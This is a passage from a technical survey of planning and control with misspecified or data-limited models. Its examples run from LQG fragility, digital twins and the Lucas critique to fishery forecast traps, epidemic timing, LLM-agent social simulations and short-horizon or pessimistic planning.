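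A stability margin is the amount by which the real system can differ from the model before the controlled system becomes unstable. The linear quadratic regulator has a guaranteed margin when it has access to the whole state and acts continuously rather than in steps. In 1978, John Doyle showed by example that linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control has no guaranteed margin. For any tolerance, however small, there are systems that become unstable under their optimal LQG controller when the model is wrong by less than that tolerance.

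Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, built a discrete-time example inspired by Doyle's. The state has two parts, the input acts on the second, and the sensor measures only the first:

next x₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ + w

next x₂ = 2x₂ + θu + w

measurement = x₁ + v

The same random disturbance w, with variance 1, affects both parts. The penalty for each step is (x₁ + x₂)² + σu², where σ is also the variance of the sensor noise v. The true value of θ, the unknown effect of the input, is 1.

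When σ = 0.01, a controller that sees both x₁ and x₂ becomes unstable if the real input is 10% stronger than the model's, while the LQG controller, which sees only the noisy measurement, becomes unstable if the real input is 0.1% stronger. As in the scalar example, the dangerous mistake is to underestimate the input's effect.

The margin shrinks as σ does. With a small penalty on input and a precise sensor, the optimal design reacts very strongly in one direction and leaves the system close to instability in another, where each step multiplies errors by about 1 − √σ, or 0.9 when σ = 0.01. Both the controller and the filter have such a slow direction, and a wrong θ makes the slow errors of one feed those of the other. In discrete time, the guaranteed margin for controllers that see the whole state also no longer holds, and in this example their margin is less than 2√σ.

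### How much data a fragile system needs

Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the cost of learning such a controller from a fixed log. It depends on two quantities. The first, H, is the sensitivity of the cost to an error in the parameter. For a small error e, the extra cost is about ½He². The second is the Fisher information I, which measures how much one recorded run reveals about the parameter. With one unknown parameter and N runs,

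extra cost ≥ H / (4 · I · N)

The bound applies to the worst case among systems very close to the one of interest, once N is large enough. It holds for any method of computing a linear controller from the log, subject to a technical limit on how close to instability the controller can be. Giving the controller a stack of past measurements, as is common in reinforcement learning, therefore doesn't avoid the bound.

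Certainty equivalence reaches H/(2IN) as N grows, within a factor of two of the bound. In the scalar example of complete cancellation, H is 2.42 and I is 1 per record, which gives the 1.21/N found earlier. Certainty equivalence is therefore not the cause of the fragility when data are plentiful and the model class is right. With little data, however, a fixed robust controller that ignores the log may do better than one fitted to it.

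For the two-part system, H is about 2048/σ^1.5 when σ is small, while the information from a fixed stabilizing policy and the best achievable cost both approach constants. Reducing σ by a factor of 100 makes H a thousand times larger, so achieving the same extra cost takes a thousand times as many runs. If the controller measures the whole state, the same reduction makes H only about ten times larger.

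A more precise sensor makes learning harder because the optimal controller reacts more strongly to its measurements. An engineer can avoid this by designing the controller as if the sensor were noisier than it is, but doing so sacrifices some performance when data are plentiful. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues call their example contrived but note that similar sensitivity occurs in systems that respond strongly to some combinations of inputs and weakly to others.

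Sensitive systems can be easier to learn when they produce more informative data. Tsiamis and colleagues give the example of a scalar system without inputs, where the next x is ax plus noise. After T steps, the typical error in the estimate of a is about √((1 − a²)/T). With 100 steps, this is 0.087 for a = 0.5 but 0.031 for a = 0.95. Disturbances last longer in the system closer to instability, so each one provides more evidence about a.

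Two other examples from Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues show that partial measurement can remove this compensation. In one, the system first responds to a correction by moving in the wrong direction. As a design parameter ξ approaches zero, the state becomes harder to infer from the sensor. The information grows at most as 1/ξ³, but the sensitivity grows at least as 1/ξ⁷, so halving ξ multiplies the lower bound on the extra cost by about 16.

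In the other example, a parameter s sets how strongly the sensor responds to the second part of the state. When s is large, the sensitivity grows in proportion to s and the information falls as 1/s², so doubling s requires eight times as much data, even though the best achievable cost stays near 28. Adding random test inputs with a standard deviation of 10 gives about ten times as much information, but it still falls as 1/s².

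Over a range of smaller values of s, with different noise, increasing s reduces both the best achievable cost and the sensitivity but makes the unknown parameter harder to estimate. The best sensor therefore has a smaller s when the data log is short than when it is long.

The bound also assumes a correct model class. To show what happens when the class is wrong, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues changed the two-part example so that the input could affect both parts of the state. The learner estimates the effect on the first part but keeps the effect on the second fixed at 1 + ε, when the true value is 1. With enough data, the estimate for the first part becomes exact, but ε remains. The extra cost then scales as ε²H, which grows without limit as σ falls towards zero. This formula is an approximation for small errors in a stable system. At σ = 0.01, setting the input's effect on the second part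 0.1% too low is enough to make the system unstable.

### Houses, data centres and their digital twins

Heating and cooling systems are usually far less prone to instability. An unheated house drifts towards the outdoor temperature, and a heater has a maximum output, so a wrong model is more likely to waste energy or make rooms uncomfortable than to cause growing temperature swings. Delay is still a problem, particularly with underfloor heating, because the floor warms slowly and keeps releasing heat after the supply stops.

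In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) tested a learned controller in an occupied house. They trained several policies in a digital twin of the house, built in the physics-based building simulator EnergyPlus. The best policy then ran the real heating for part of a season without further training, setting the temperature of the water from the heat pump and opening or closing the valves to the floor circuits. Indoor temperatures stayed within the required comfort limits.

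Heat from sunlight was one of the main differences between the twin and the house. The scalar system suggests why this kind of error can be fairly harmless. If the model leaves out a constant push of 1 per step, x settles at an average of 1 instead of 0 under the controller with a gain of 1.1. The push does not change how the system responds to its input, so it can't make the system unstable. Similarly, unexpected sunshine warms a room without changing the effect of the floor heating, and the controller can respond to the higher temperature. But staying within comfort limits is a pass-or-fail result, so it doesn't show how much extra energy the controller used because of the error.

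Controllers in real buildings sometimes fail for reasons that have little to do with the model. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control (2025)* describes an earlier comparison of advanced controllers in which a form of model predictive control cut energy use by over 50% and reinforcement learning cut it by 48%. Performance depended on the structure of the model, but when controllers failed, the cause was often a communication error between software systems. An engineer who sees a controller do worse in a building than in the building's digital twin should check for such errors before refitting the model.

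Measurement errors can also reduce performance without causing instability. *Quantifying and combining uncertainty for improving the behavior of Digital Twin Systems* (Deantoni, Muñoz and colleagues, 2024) studies an incubator whose heater switches on and off at set temperatures. Its two sensors are each accurate to within half a degree. The paper simulates the physical incubator as well as its twin, so the true temperature is known. Sensor noise made the controller switch the heater too early, and its timing drifted away from that of a controller with perfect readings. When the controller instead waited for high confidence that the temperature had crossed the limit, it followed the ideal timing more closely.

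A digital twin that closely matches past measurements may still give a poor estimate of what a new controller will save. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, built a twin of a real data centre's cooling system and calibrated it with historical records. Its average prediction error ranged from 0.5% for return-water temperature to 2.9% for chilled-water pump power, and was 1.9% for the whole cooling plant's power. They then trained controllers in the twin and compared them with a conventional rule-based controller.

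| Controller | Energy saved in the twin | Temperature and humidity limits |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, air handlers only | 3.08% | always met |
| Learned, air handlers and water temperature | 4.09% | always met |

The abstract describes these savings as the result of case studies on a real-world cooling system, but the researchers calculated them in the twin. They are predictions of what the controllers would save in the data centre, and there are reasons to expect the actual savings to be lower.

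The calibration errors apply to how operators ran the plant in the past. The second controller consistently chose colder water than the conventional one. In the twin, this raised chiller power and lowered pump power, which was the least accurate of the calibrated quantities. Controlling the water temperature added only 1 percentage point to the saving, about half the average error in total plant power. The comparison would largely cancel an error common to both controllers, but not one specific to colder water.

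The researchers also used the twin to choose among policies trained with different algorithms and settings, so the predicted saving for the chosen policy is probably too high (the optimizer's curse). Running that policy in the data centre, then replaying the same weather and computing load in the twin, would separate these errors from the effects of ordinary changes in operating conditions.

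## Models of fisheries, epidemics and economies

Fisheries managers, health ministries and central banks can seldom test a model's prediction by experiment, because closing a fishery or a country's schools just to learn the effect is expensive and may do harm. An engineer who doubts a digital twin's prediction, by contrast, can run the new controller in the building for a week and compare. Data are also scarce. A fishery typically adds one stock estimate a year to its log, so forty years of records contain about forty transitions, all from a single history. People also change their behaviour when the policy changes, as fishing crews do when they learn of a new catch limit.

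Short historical records lead to large sampling error, and a lack of experiments leaves gaps in the data's coverage. Changes in behaviour are harder to guard against, because they can make a model wrong even if it fit all the past data.

### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas described this problem in 1976. The equations in an economic model summarize decisions that people made under the policies of the time, and those decisions depended partly on what people expected the government to do. A new policy changes these expectations, which changes people's decisions and therefore the equations that describe them.

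The classic example is the Phillips curve, a tendency in past records for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Suppose that unemployment, in percent, follows

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

When prices rise faster than people expected at the time they agreed their wages, labour becomes cheaper for employers, who hire more. Suppose also that inflation has always varied at random around 2%, so that everyone expects 2%. A model fitted to these records is

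unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

The model's relation between inflation and unemployment is exactly right under the old policy. A planner that uses this relation to target 3% unemployment therefore sets inflation at 6%. The plan works in the first year because people still expect 2% inflation. Once they expect 6%, unemployment returns to 5%, but inflation stays at 6%.

The fitted model omits expected inflation. Expected inflation never changed under the old policy, so leaving it out caused no error, and no test on held-out records could have revealed the omission. A better fit can't help, because 6% inflation leads to 3% unemployment when it is a surprise and 5% when it is a settled rule, and no transition model that leaves out expectations can match both.

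Adding records from the new policy does not correct the fitted line. If half the data come from each policy once expectations have settled, and inflation varies around each policy's average with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best-fitting line is 5.4 − 0.1 × inflation. This line still predicts that raising inflation will lower unemployment.

*Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, proposes that analysts keep using existing models but let expectations adjust when policy changes, on the assumption that people forecast rationally. The paper tries this on two existing models of the US economy, one from the St. Louis Fed and one known as FRB-MIT-Penn, in slightly adapted form, and simulates what happens when the money supply grows at various constant rates. The method replaces one assumption about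 behaviour with another, which may also be wrong. If people forecast with simple rules of thumb that stay the same when policy changes, the old equations may be more accurate than Lucas feared.

Inflation and unemployment were both high at the same time in the 1970s, which the fitted trade-off had not predicted. Economists still disagree about how much of this came from changed expectations. Oil prices also jumped in those years, and with only one history to examine, the two effects are hard to separate.

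### The forecast trap

A model can mislead a manager even if nobody's behaviour changes. In *The Forecast Trap*, Boettiger (2022) simulated fisheries in which the model with the better forecasts led to the worse outcome, a case of objective mismatch.

In the first fishery, striped bass and cormorants both feed on river herring. The simulated "real" system has five species, three of them competing kinds of herring, but the manager can count only the bass and the cormorants. At the start, the manager sets one fixed fishing effort for bass and another for herring. Conserving cormorants counts for half the score, and each of the two catches counts for a quarter. Both of the manager's models treat the herring as one species. Model A otherwise keeps the real pattern of who eats whom, while model B omits the link between bass and herring and oversimplifies the one between cormorants and herring.

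Model A correctly predicted that both counted species would decline steadily under its own best policy, but that policy achieved 38% of the best attainable score. Model B overestimated the bass population and underestimated the cormorant population, and the actual numbers fell well outside its predicted range. Its policy still scored almost as well as one computed from the true system.

The second fishery has a single species, and the manager sets a new catch limit each year after measuring the stock. Over 100 simulated runs of 100 steps, model 2 forecast much better than model 1, both with and without fishing. The forecasts were made before the observations, so overfitting can't explain their accuracy. But managing the fishery with model 2 left fewer fish and earned less. Boettiger used dynamic programming to find the policy with the largest long-term catch under each model, so a poor search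 can't explain this result.

Boettiger explains this with a result that Reed proved in 1979. If random variation is small and future catches count as much as present ones, the best policy keeps the stock at the size where it grows fastest. A model therefore gives the right policy if its growth curve peaks in the right place, even if the predicted growth is far too high or too low. For example, a made-up stock x, measured as a share of its unfished size, grows by x²(1 − x) a year. One model predicts growth of 0.5x(1 − x) and the other predicts 0.8x(1 − 0.75x).

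| Stock left after fishing | Real growth | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| 0.60 | 0.144 | 0.120 | 0.264 |
| 0.67 | 0.148 | 0.111 | 0.267 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 |

The accurate model is closer to the truth in every row, but its growth peaks at a stock of 0.5, so a manager who uses it catches 0.125 a year. The inaccurate model predicts nearly twice the actual catch, but its growth peaks at 0.67, as real growth does. A manager who uses it therefore catches 0.148 a year, 19% more, and leaves a third more fish in the water.

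Boettiger then tested adaptive management, in which the manager holds a probability for each candidate model and updates it by Bayes' rule after every count. The manager began 99% sure of model 1, whose policy was nearly optimal. A single update moved almost all the probability to model 2, and both the catch and the stock fell. Boettiger reports that the discounted return was 58% lower than if the manager had used model 1 throughout. With 42 candidate models of the same mathematical form, the loss was 32%. In both cases, a manager who kept the original probabilities did better.

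When no candidate model is correct, Bayes' rule normally favours the one that forecasts best, whatever policy it leads to. The manager also gets no warning, because the stocks and catches keep matching model 2's predictions.

These fisheries are simulated, and Boettiger says that such examples can't establish how common the trap is in practice. They also don't justify preferring bad forecasts, because Boettiger knew which inaccurate model had its peak in the right place, whereas a real manager would have to pick it out from many that don't. Given enough data, a set of candidate models broad enough to include the true growth curve would also have solved the problem in the one-species fishery.

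### Policies that keep a wrong model in place

The made-up stock also shows how a policy can keep a model's errors from being discovered. Suppose the manager knows the unfished size and fits only the growth rate r in the formula rx(1 − x). This formula peaks at a stock of 0.5 for any r, so the manager always fishes the stock down to 0.5. Real growth there is 0.125, which the formula matches exactly when r is 0.5, so data from further years at this stock size will keep fitting the model.

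Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define this kind of resting point for agents whose models may be wrong. Each agent's strategy must be optimal given the agent's belief, and the belief must be the one, among those the agent considers possible, that best fits the data the strategies produce. Best fit again means the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, but here the data come from the policy that is optimal under the model.

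The manager's model is an extreme case because it makes no error at the stock size its policy maintains. A Berk–Nash equilibrium requires only that no other model the agent considers is a better fit to the data its policy produces. An older idea, self-confirming equilibrium, covers agents whose model class is right but who hold wrong beliefs about actions they never take. Trying those actions would fix this coverage gap, but it may not be enough when the model class is wrong. If the manager leaves a stock of 0.6 one year, growth is 0.144 instead of the predicted 0.120, which shows that something is wrong. But the manager has to change the formula to change the plan, since predicted growth peaks at a stock of 0.5 however r is refitted.

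*Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015) extends the definition to systems whose state carries over from one period to the next. One of its examples is a monopolist who believes that today's price does not affect tomorrow's demand. In another, an investor with a wrong model of random shocks underestimates productivity and so invests too little. An equilibrium is not guaranteed to exist. *On Existence of Berk-Nash Equilibria in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2022) gives an example in which the state never settles into a stable long-run distribution, so there is no fixed mix of data for a belief to fit.

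These theorems show that an idealized learner can keep a wrong model even with unlimited data. It would take an experiment to find out whether a particular fishery or central bank is doing the same.

### Real microcosms and simulated interventions

*Ecosystem models cannot predict the consequences of conservation decisions* (Lubiana Botelho, Jeynes Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested ecosystem models against records of living populations in 110 laboratory microcosms. Each microcosm held three to five interacting species of ciliates, single-celled organisms that live in water. Video sampling gave a daily estimate of every species' abundance for 19 days. Conservation managers rarely have data this good, and usually count only a few of the species present.

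The researchers fitted a standard ecosystem model, the generalized Lotka–Volterra model:

growth rate of species i, per individual = rᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼ nⱼ

Here nⱼ is the abundance of species j, and aᵢⱼ is the effect that each of its members has on species i. Including the starting abundances, the model has 15 parameters for three species, fitted to 57 counts, and 35 for five species, fitted to 95 counts. For each microcosm, the researchers kept 500 sets of parameters that fitted the records about equally well.

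The models were first fitted to 18 days of data and used to forecast the nineteenth. Across all the microcosms, none of the 50 best models predicted every species to within 25%. Assuming no change from the day before worked about as well as the models. Errors in the final day's counts made the test harder, but they affected both forecasts.

The researchers simulated suppressing one species and followed the others for three more steps. They called a prediction unambiguous if at least 85% of the 500 models agreed on whether a species would increase or decrease. Predictions were ambiguous for 91% of the simulated interventions. The models also disagreed about which species competed and which ate which, so the type of relationship could be determined in fewer than 1% of cases.

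The common precaution of varying each parameter slightly around its best value to see whether the recommendation changes would miss much of this uncertainty. In one microcosm, two models with very different parameters made similar forecasts, while two with nearly the same parameters diverged within three steps.

The forecasts for day 19 were wrong about real organisms, but nobody carried out the interventions, so the study shows only that the models disagreed about their effects, not how often a majority of the models would have been wrong. The paper's title claims more than that. Having too little data, and none from interventions, could explain the disagreement at least as well as a wrong form of equation. Earlier tests on simulated data had more encouraging results, but Lubiana Botelho and colleagues note that those tests fitted the same equations that had generated the data, so the models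 could not have been misspecified.

### Epidemic measures that start on the wrong day

A policy can be fragile even if the model behind it is exactly right. Morris, Rossine and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control*, studied the standard SIR model, which divides a population into susceptible, infectious and recovered shares S, I and R:

new infections per day = b · β · S · I

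recoveries per day = γ · I

Distancing rules and similar measures lower b from 1 to as little as 0, but only for a limited time, because societies can't keep them up indefinitely. The goal is to keep the peak of I as low as possible so that hospitals can cope. The parameter values resemble those of COVID-19, with an infectious person infecting three others on average at the start of the epidemic and staying infectious for 14 days. The measures can last 28 days.

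The best plan provably has two phases: it holds the number of infectious people constant while the pool of susceptible people shrinks, then stops all transmission until the intervention ends. For very short interventions, the best plan skips the first phase. A simpler plan with one fixed level of strictness works nearly as well, and both cut the peak from about 30% of the population to under 15%. Stopping all transmission for the full 28 days brings the peak to well under 20%.

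All of these plans depend on the starting date. The table shows the solutions of the paper's equations for the two-phase plan when its schedule is designed for the ideal date but started on a different one.

| Start of the 28 days | Highest share infectious at once |
|---|---|
| One week early | 21% |
| Three days early | 17% |
| Ideal day | 14% |
| Three days late | 18% |
| One week late | 24% |
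| No intervention | 30% |

Morris and colleagues describe the peak after a week's delay as barely reduced. By these figures, the delay loses about 60% of the benefit.

The plan is this sensitive because it waits until 14% of the population is infectious, when that number is still growing by about 10% a day. If the measures start late, the epidemic peaks before they begin. If they start early, more susceptible people remain for a second wave, but that wave comes later and grows more slowly, so there is time to respond. Undercounting is as dangerous as delay, because a health ministry that detects half of all infections and waits for a recorded 14% would start when 28% of the population is infectious, just below the peak of an uncontrolled epidemic.

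Weak measures that last throughout the epidemic don't depend on choosing the right starting date. In the same equations, a permanent 25% cut in transmission keeps the peak to about 20%. That is lower than the peak when the 28-day plan starts a week early or late, but higher than when it starts three days early or late. Morris and colleagues found that combining such measures with a short, timed intervention makes a late start much less harmful.

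The study used no field data, and mistiming could do more or less harm in reality than in the model. The model assumes that everyone mixes evenly and that only official measures change how much people meet. In a real epidemic, people may stay at home before any order or stop complying after a few weeks. The Lucas critique therefore applies, because a transmission rate fitted before the policy may not hold during it.

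### Populations of language models

Large language models offer another way to simulate a society. A researcher writes a description, called a persona, for each simulated person, or agent. The language model then generates what each agent says and does, and the researcher adds up the results. The researcher can also describe a new policy in the prompts and simulate how the agents react, but this answers the Lucas critique only if they react as people would.

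*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) offers the best case for using such simulations in policy. It describes 16 months of work with a university's emergency-preparedness team. The first simulation had 100 agents spreading rumours online after an emergency announcement. The team distrusted it because they had no records of private conversations to check it against. The researchers therefore switched to simulating a stadium evacuation during graduation, since graduation happens every year and everyone could watch it. A version with 3,000 student agents showed crowds colliding well before they reached the exits, and the team used recordings of it to train the volunteers who direct the crowd.

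More than half of the people at the real ceremony were family and friends. Many students went to find them afterwards, which caused the worst congestion near the family seats. The simulation had no families. The researchers found this misspecification by observing the real ceremony, after the team had already used the model in training. The final version had about 13,000 agents, including families. A language model, GPT-4.1, made their decisions and wrote their messages, while fixed rules moved them around the stadium.

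Three members of the team judged that the new version matched their experience of an ordinary graduation. In a simulated storm, opening an unused exit cut the time to evacuate 80% of the crowd by 23%, while moving the volunteers made little difference. The exit proposal went to a feasibility review. The team adopted proposals to train volunteers to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones, and to use different procedures for different emergencies.

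No emergency has tested these changes. People leaving a ceremony may also behave differently from people fleeing a threat, so a simulation's match with an ordinary day is limited evidence about a crisis. The simulation was useful mainly because it gave the team something specific to correct and discuss. Li and colleagues likewise present it as an aid to training and planning rather than a source of forecasts.

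### From plausible individuals to wrong totals

Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, argue that a simulation can have believable individual agents and still get their collective behavior wrong. One reason is that agents played by the same language model tend to be too similar.

A simulation that gives every agent the average trait of a varied population can produce the opposite of what that population would do. Suppose 100 people will each join a protest once enough others have joined, and the number they wait for runs from 0 for the boldest to 99 for the most cautious. The boldest person starts, the next follows, and eventually all 100 join. If every simulated agent instead waits for the average number, about 50, nobody starts the protest.

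In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found evidence that LLM agents commonly vary less than the people they simulate. Of the 21 studies they reviewed, 14 compared their agents with evidence about people. All 14 checked averages, but only nine checked variation, and most of those nine found that the agents varied less than people. In a game where players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, GPT-4 reproduced the most popular human answers but gave the less common ones far too rarely.

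Wu and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Bisbee and colleagues that compared ChatGPT's answers to a US election survey with those of real respondents. ChatGPT came close to the average opinions, but its answers varied much less. Statistical analyses of the simulated answers often disagreed with the same analyses of the real ones, and sometimes reversed the conclusion. The same prompt also produced different answers at different times. Unlike the failures in Boettiger's fisheries, these were measured against real people, but they concern opinions rather than responses to a policy.

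Simulations whose agents only exchange messages can also lack the part of the world that a policy acts on. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, give the example of a platform that slows the spread of misinformation by changing which posts people see. If the simulation has no ranking system, the researcher can only describe the change in a prompt, and the result may show a false effect or miss a real one. Li and Tao add that training a model on people's accounts of their motives may improve how it describes those motives without making it act on them when incentives change, which it must do to escape the Lucas critique.

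### The effect of a persona's layout

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, May 2026) measured how far results depend on choices that should not matter. Two agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Every persona described a strategic player who wants the highest payoff. The researchers changed only the layout of this description, using a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and ran each version 30 times.

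With GPT-5.2, agents with the bulleted list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than agents with the paragraph. The size of the effect depended heavily on the language model.

| Language model | Difference in cooperation due to layout |
|---|---|
| claude-haiku-4-5 | about 77 points |
| gpt-5.2 | 76 points |
| gemini-2.5-flash | about 36 points |
| deepseek-v3.2 | about 1 point |

More runs would give a more precise estimate of a cooperation rate that still depends on the layout, so they would not remove this error. Other choices mattered much less, and changing how the agents saw the game's history mostly moved cooperation by less than 10 points.

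In a second simulation, 100 agents with fixed opinions about regulating AI posted and replied on a social network. Showing them ten recommended posts instead of five raised the share of interactions between like-minded agents from 54% to 57%. Starting from a network with slightly more links between like-minded agents raised it from 46% to 54%, so that most interactions were between like-minded agents. Ye and colleagues don't count this second result as a fault, because real networks differ in the same way. It limits the claim to certain kinds of network, whereas a change caused by the layout of a prompt can't be interpreted that way.

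They call for audits that vary these choices systematically, with the strictest audits for simulations that guide policy. One objection is that every research method is sensitive to its design. They reply that other fields have developed routine checks for this, and that simulations with language models need their own. Another objection is the cost of testing every choice with several models. They would limit this cost by first testing the choices most likely to affect the particular claim.

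An audit of this kind can show that a result is unreliable, but a result that passes may still be wrong about people. The 1-point difference for deepseek-v3.2 means that its cooperation rate hardly depends on the layout, but only data from people can show whether they would cooperate at that rate in the same game.

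## Methods for planning with an imperfect model

Planners can seldom wait for a correct model, so they have to decide how far to rely on the one they have. They can look less far ahead, avoid actions with uncertain results, or prepare for many possible models at once. They can also correct their plans with results from the real system. Some of these methods reduce only the harm from sampling error, while others help even when no model in the class is right.

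### Shorter planning horizons

The simplest change is to fit the model as usual but plan with a smaller discount factor than the task's own. This saves computing time, and *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that the resulting policy can also earn more reward when the model is fitted to little data.

Let H be the planner's effective horizon and H* the task's. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the planner knows them exactly, and that the log has n samples of each of the S · A state-action pairs. With probability 1 − δ, the loss in value is at most

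(H* − H) + 2H² √( log(2SA|Π|/δ) / 2n )

The first term bounds the loss from ignoring distant rewards, and the second bounds the loss from sampling error. H is squared for the same reason as in the simulation lemma. The factor of 2 appears because the model's value estimate may be too low for the best policy as well as too high for the chosen one.

|Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal, at the planner's discount factor, under some transition model. At a discount factor of 0, only the immediate reward counts. Barring ties, a single policy is then optimal under every transition model, so errors in the model can't change the plan. The number grows with the discount factor until it includes nearly every policy. As with the optimizer's curse, a planner with more policies to choose from is more likely to pick one that the model overrates.

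With 10 states, 2 actions, a task horizon of 100 steps, 95% confidence and |Π| at its maximum of 1,024, the bound is lowest at a planning horizon of about 10 steps when each state-action pair has 10,000 samples, and about 96 steps when each has a million. With 10,000 samples, the bound is nearly useless as a guarantee because it allows a loss of 95 when no policy is worth more than 100. But it still shows why the best planning horizon should lengthen as the amount of logged data grows.

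Jiang and colleagues tested how the best discount factor for planning depends on the amount of data, using 1,000 random systems with 10 states and 2 actions, in which each action could lead to five of the states. The logs contained 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random actions, or about 2.5 to 25 visits per state-action pair. The task's discount factor was 0.99, but the best factor for planning averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, an effective horizon of under three steps. The best factor rose with the amount of data, on average and in almost every system. They found a similar pattern in a tree search with an exact model, where the best search depth increased with the number of simulated runs per decision.

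Horizons this short would be a poor choice for many real systems. In these random systems, each action can lead to so many different states that the choice of action soon stops mattering, so planning far ahead gains little.

The log can help choose the planning horizon. Jiang and colleagues divided the recorded transitions into three parts and fitted one model to two parts and a second to the third. They planned in the first model with each candidate discount factor, then scored the resulting policies in the second model using the task's own factor. They repeated this with each part held out in turn and kept the factor with the best average score. The loss from this choice was close to that of the best fixed factor at every log size, even though values computed from a small validation set are biased. The check works because the two models' sampling errors are separate. It can't detect misspecification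 or coverage gaps, because both models would share them.

If the model class is wrong, the best planning horizon H also stops growing as the log gets longer. Suppose the best model in the class has an L1 error of ε. By the simulation lemma, planning with this model can lose up to about εH², in addition to the H* − H lost by planning only H steps ahead. The sum is smallest when H is about 1/(2ε), so an ε of 0.02 limits the best horizon to about 25 steps.

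### How the problem's structure changes the best horizon

The first term of the 2015 bound, H* − H, is the same for every system with a given task horizon. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, replace it with one that depends on the system. They start from the Blackwell discount factor γ_B, above which further increases no longer change the optimal policy. They then use two measures of the system. Action variation, d, is the largest L1 difference between the next-state probabilities of two actions in the same state. Value variation, κ, is the largest difference between the optimal values of two states. The loss from planning with a smaller factor γ is at most

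(d/2) · κ · (γ_B − γ) / [ (1 − γ_B)(1 − γ_B(1 − d/2)) ]

With γ_B = 0.99, γ = 0.9, κ = 2 and d = 0.1, this gives about 15, compared with 90 from the first term of the 2015 bound. Lefebvre and Durand tighten the bound further by measuring d only where the short-horizon and long-horizon policies choose different actions. The pump's speed doesn't affect the next day's weather, so d is 0 and planning one day at a time loses nothing.

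They also examined hidden state by merging the ten states in each of 10,000 random systems into eight, six, four, two or one observations. With fewer observations, the Blackwell factor and the loss from using a short horizon both tended to be lower. They then trained 150 policies to balance a pole on a simulated cart, with different discount factors and levels of sensor noise. The longest horizon did best with perfect sensors, but a shorter one could do better under moderate noise, and no horizon worked under heavy noise.

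The learning method in the cart test used no transition model, so the result concerns missing information rather than simulator errors. A short horizon doesn't always solve the problem of hidden state. In the corridor task of Talvitie, Shao and colleagues, shortening the simulation to a single step hardly helped.

Shorter horizons also work better when forecasts are unreliable. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (de-Miguel-Rodriguez, Vargunin and colleagues, 2026) simulated batteries that buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. For every type of battery, the most profitable horizon became shorter as the forecasts became less certain. The choice of horizon matters more for slow storage, such as flow batteries and hydrogen, because batteries that charge and discharge quickly make little use of distant forecasts.

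### Short predictions from recorded states

A planner can keep the task's long horizon and still limit how far the model runs on its own output. In 2019, Janner, Fu and colleagues, in *When to Trust Your Model*, proposed the following loop:

1. Run the current policy in the real system and add the results to the log.
2. Fit an ensemble of neural networks that predict the next state, the reward and the likely size of their own errors.
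3. Starting from recorded states, simulate the current policy for k steps.
4. Improve the policy with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns from these short simulations, and repeat.

Let ε_π be the largest change in the policy's action probabilities since the data were collected, and ε_m the model's one-step error under the new policy, both measured as half the L1 difference. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound on how far the predicted value can exceed the real one simplifies to

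2 [ γᵏ ε_π / (1 − γ)² + k ε_m / (1 − γ) ]

Longer simulations reduce the first term because more of the simulated behaviour comes from the new policy, but they increase the second because the model makes more errors. Using the model improves the bound only if ε_m is smaller than ε_π. With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the best k is 69 steps for an ε_m of 0.05, 11 steps for 0.09, and 0 for 0.1 or more.

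The paper's first version of this bound assumed that the model's error would rise steeply as the policy changed. Under that assumption, the best simulation length k was always zero, so the bound gave no reason to use the model. Janner and colleagues then measured the error under later policies and found that it rose less steeply for models trained on more data, which justified short simulations. They report that their method learned faster than earlier model-based methods and matched the final performance of the best model-free methods of the time.

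### Penalties and worst-case plans

Pessimistic methods deliberately assume less favourable results where the model is uncertain. The simplest replaces the predicted reward r̂ with

r̂(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here u measures uncertainty, for example as the disagreement among an ensemble of models, and λ sets how cautious the planner is. An ordinary planner can then use the model with these reduced rewards.

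Worst-case planning uses a set of plausible models instead of a single penalty. In a robust Markov decision process, each state-action pair has a set U(s, a) of possible next-state distributions, and value iteration uses the worst of them:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) V(s′) ]

Each pass takes more computation because of the inner minimum. The result can also be too cautious, because it is based on the worst case in every state at once.

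This caution can make the pump operator run slow even when running fast would be better. Suppose the operator has a log of 40 fast days and replaces the fitted risk with its upper 95% limit. Even if none of those days had a breakdown, the limit is about 0.075, which is above the break-even risk of 0.05, so the operator always runs slow.

| True risk | Better choice | Wrong choices using the fitted risk | Wrong choices using the upper limit |
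|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | slow | 8% | 0% |
| 0.02 | fast | 19% | 100% |

A wrong choice loses 1 a day in the first case and 0.6 a day in the second. With a fixed log, the cautious operator would never benefit from a safe pump. If the operator could collect more data, caution would also prevent the fast runs that might show the pump is safe. R-MAX avoids this by assuming the opposite about actions with too few trials.

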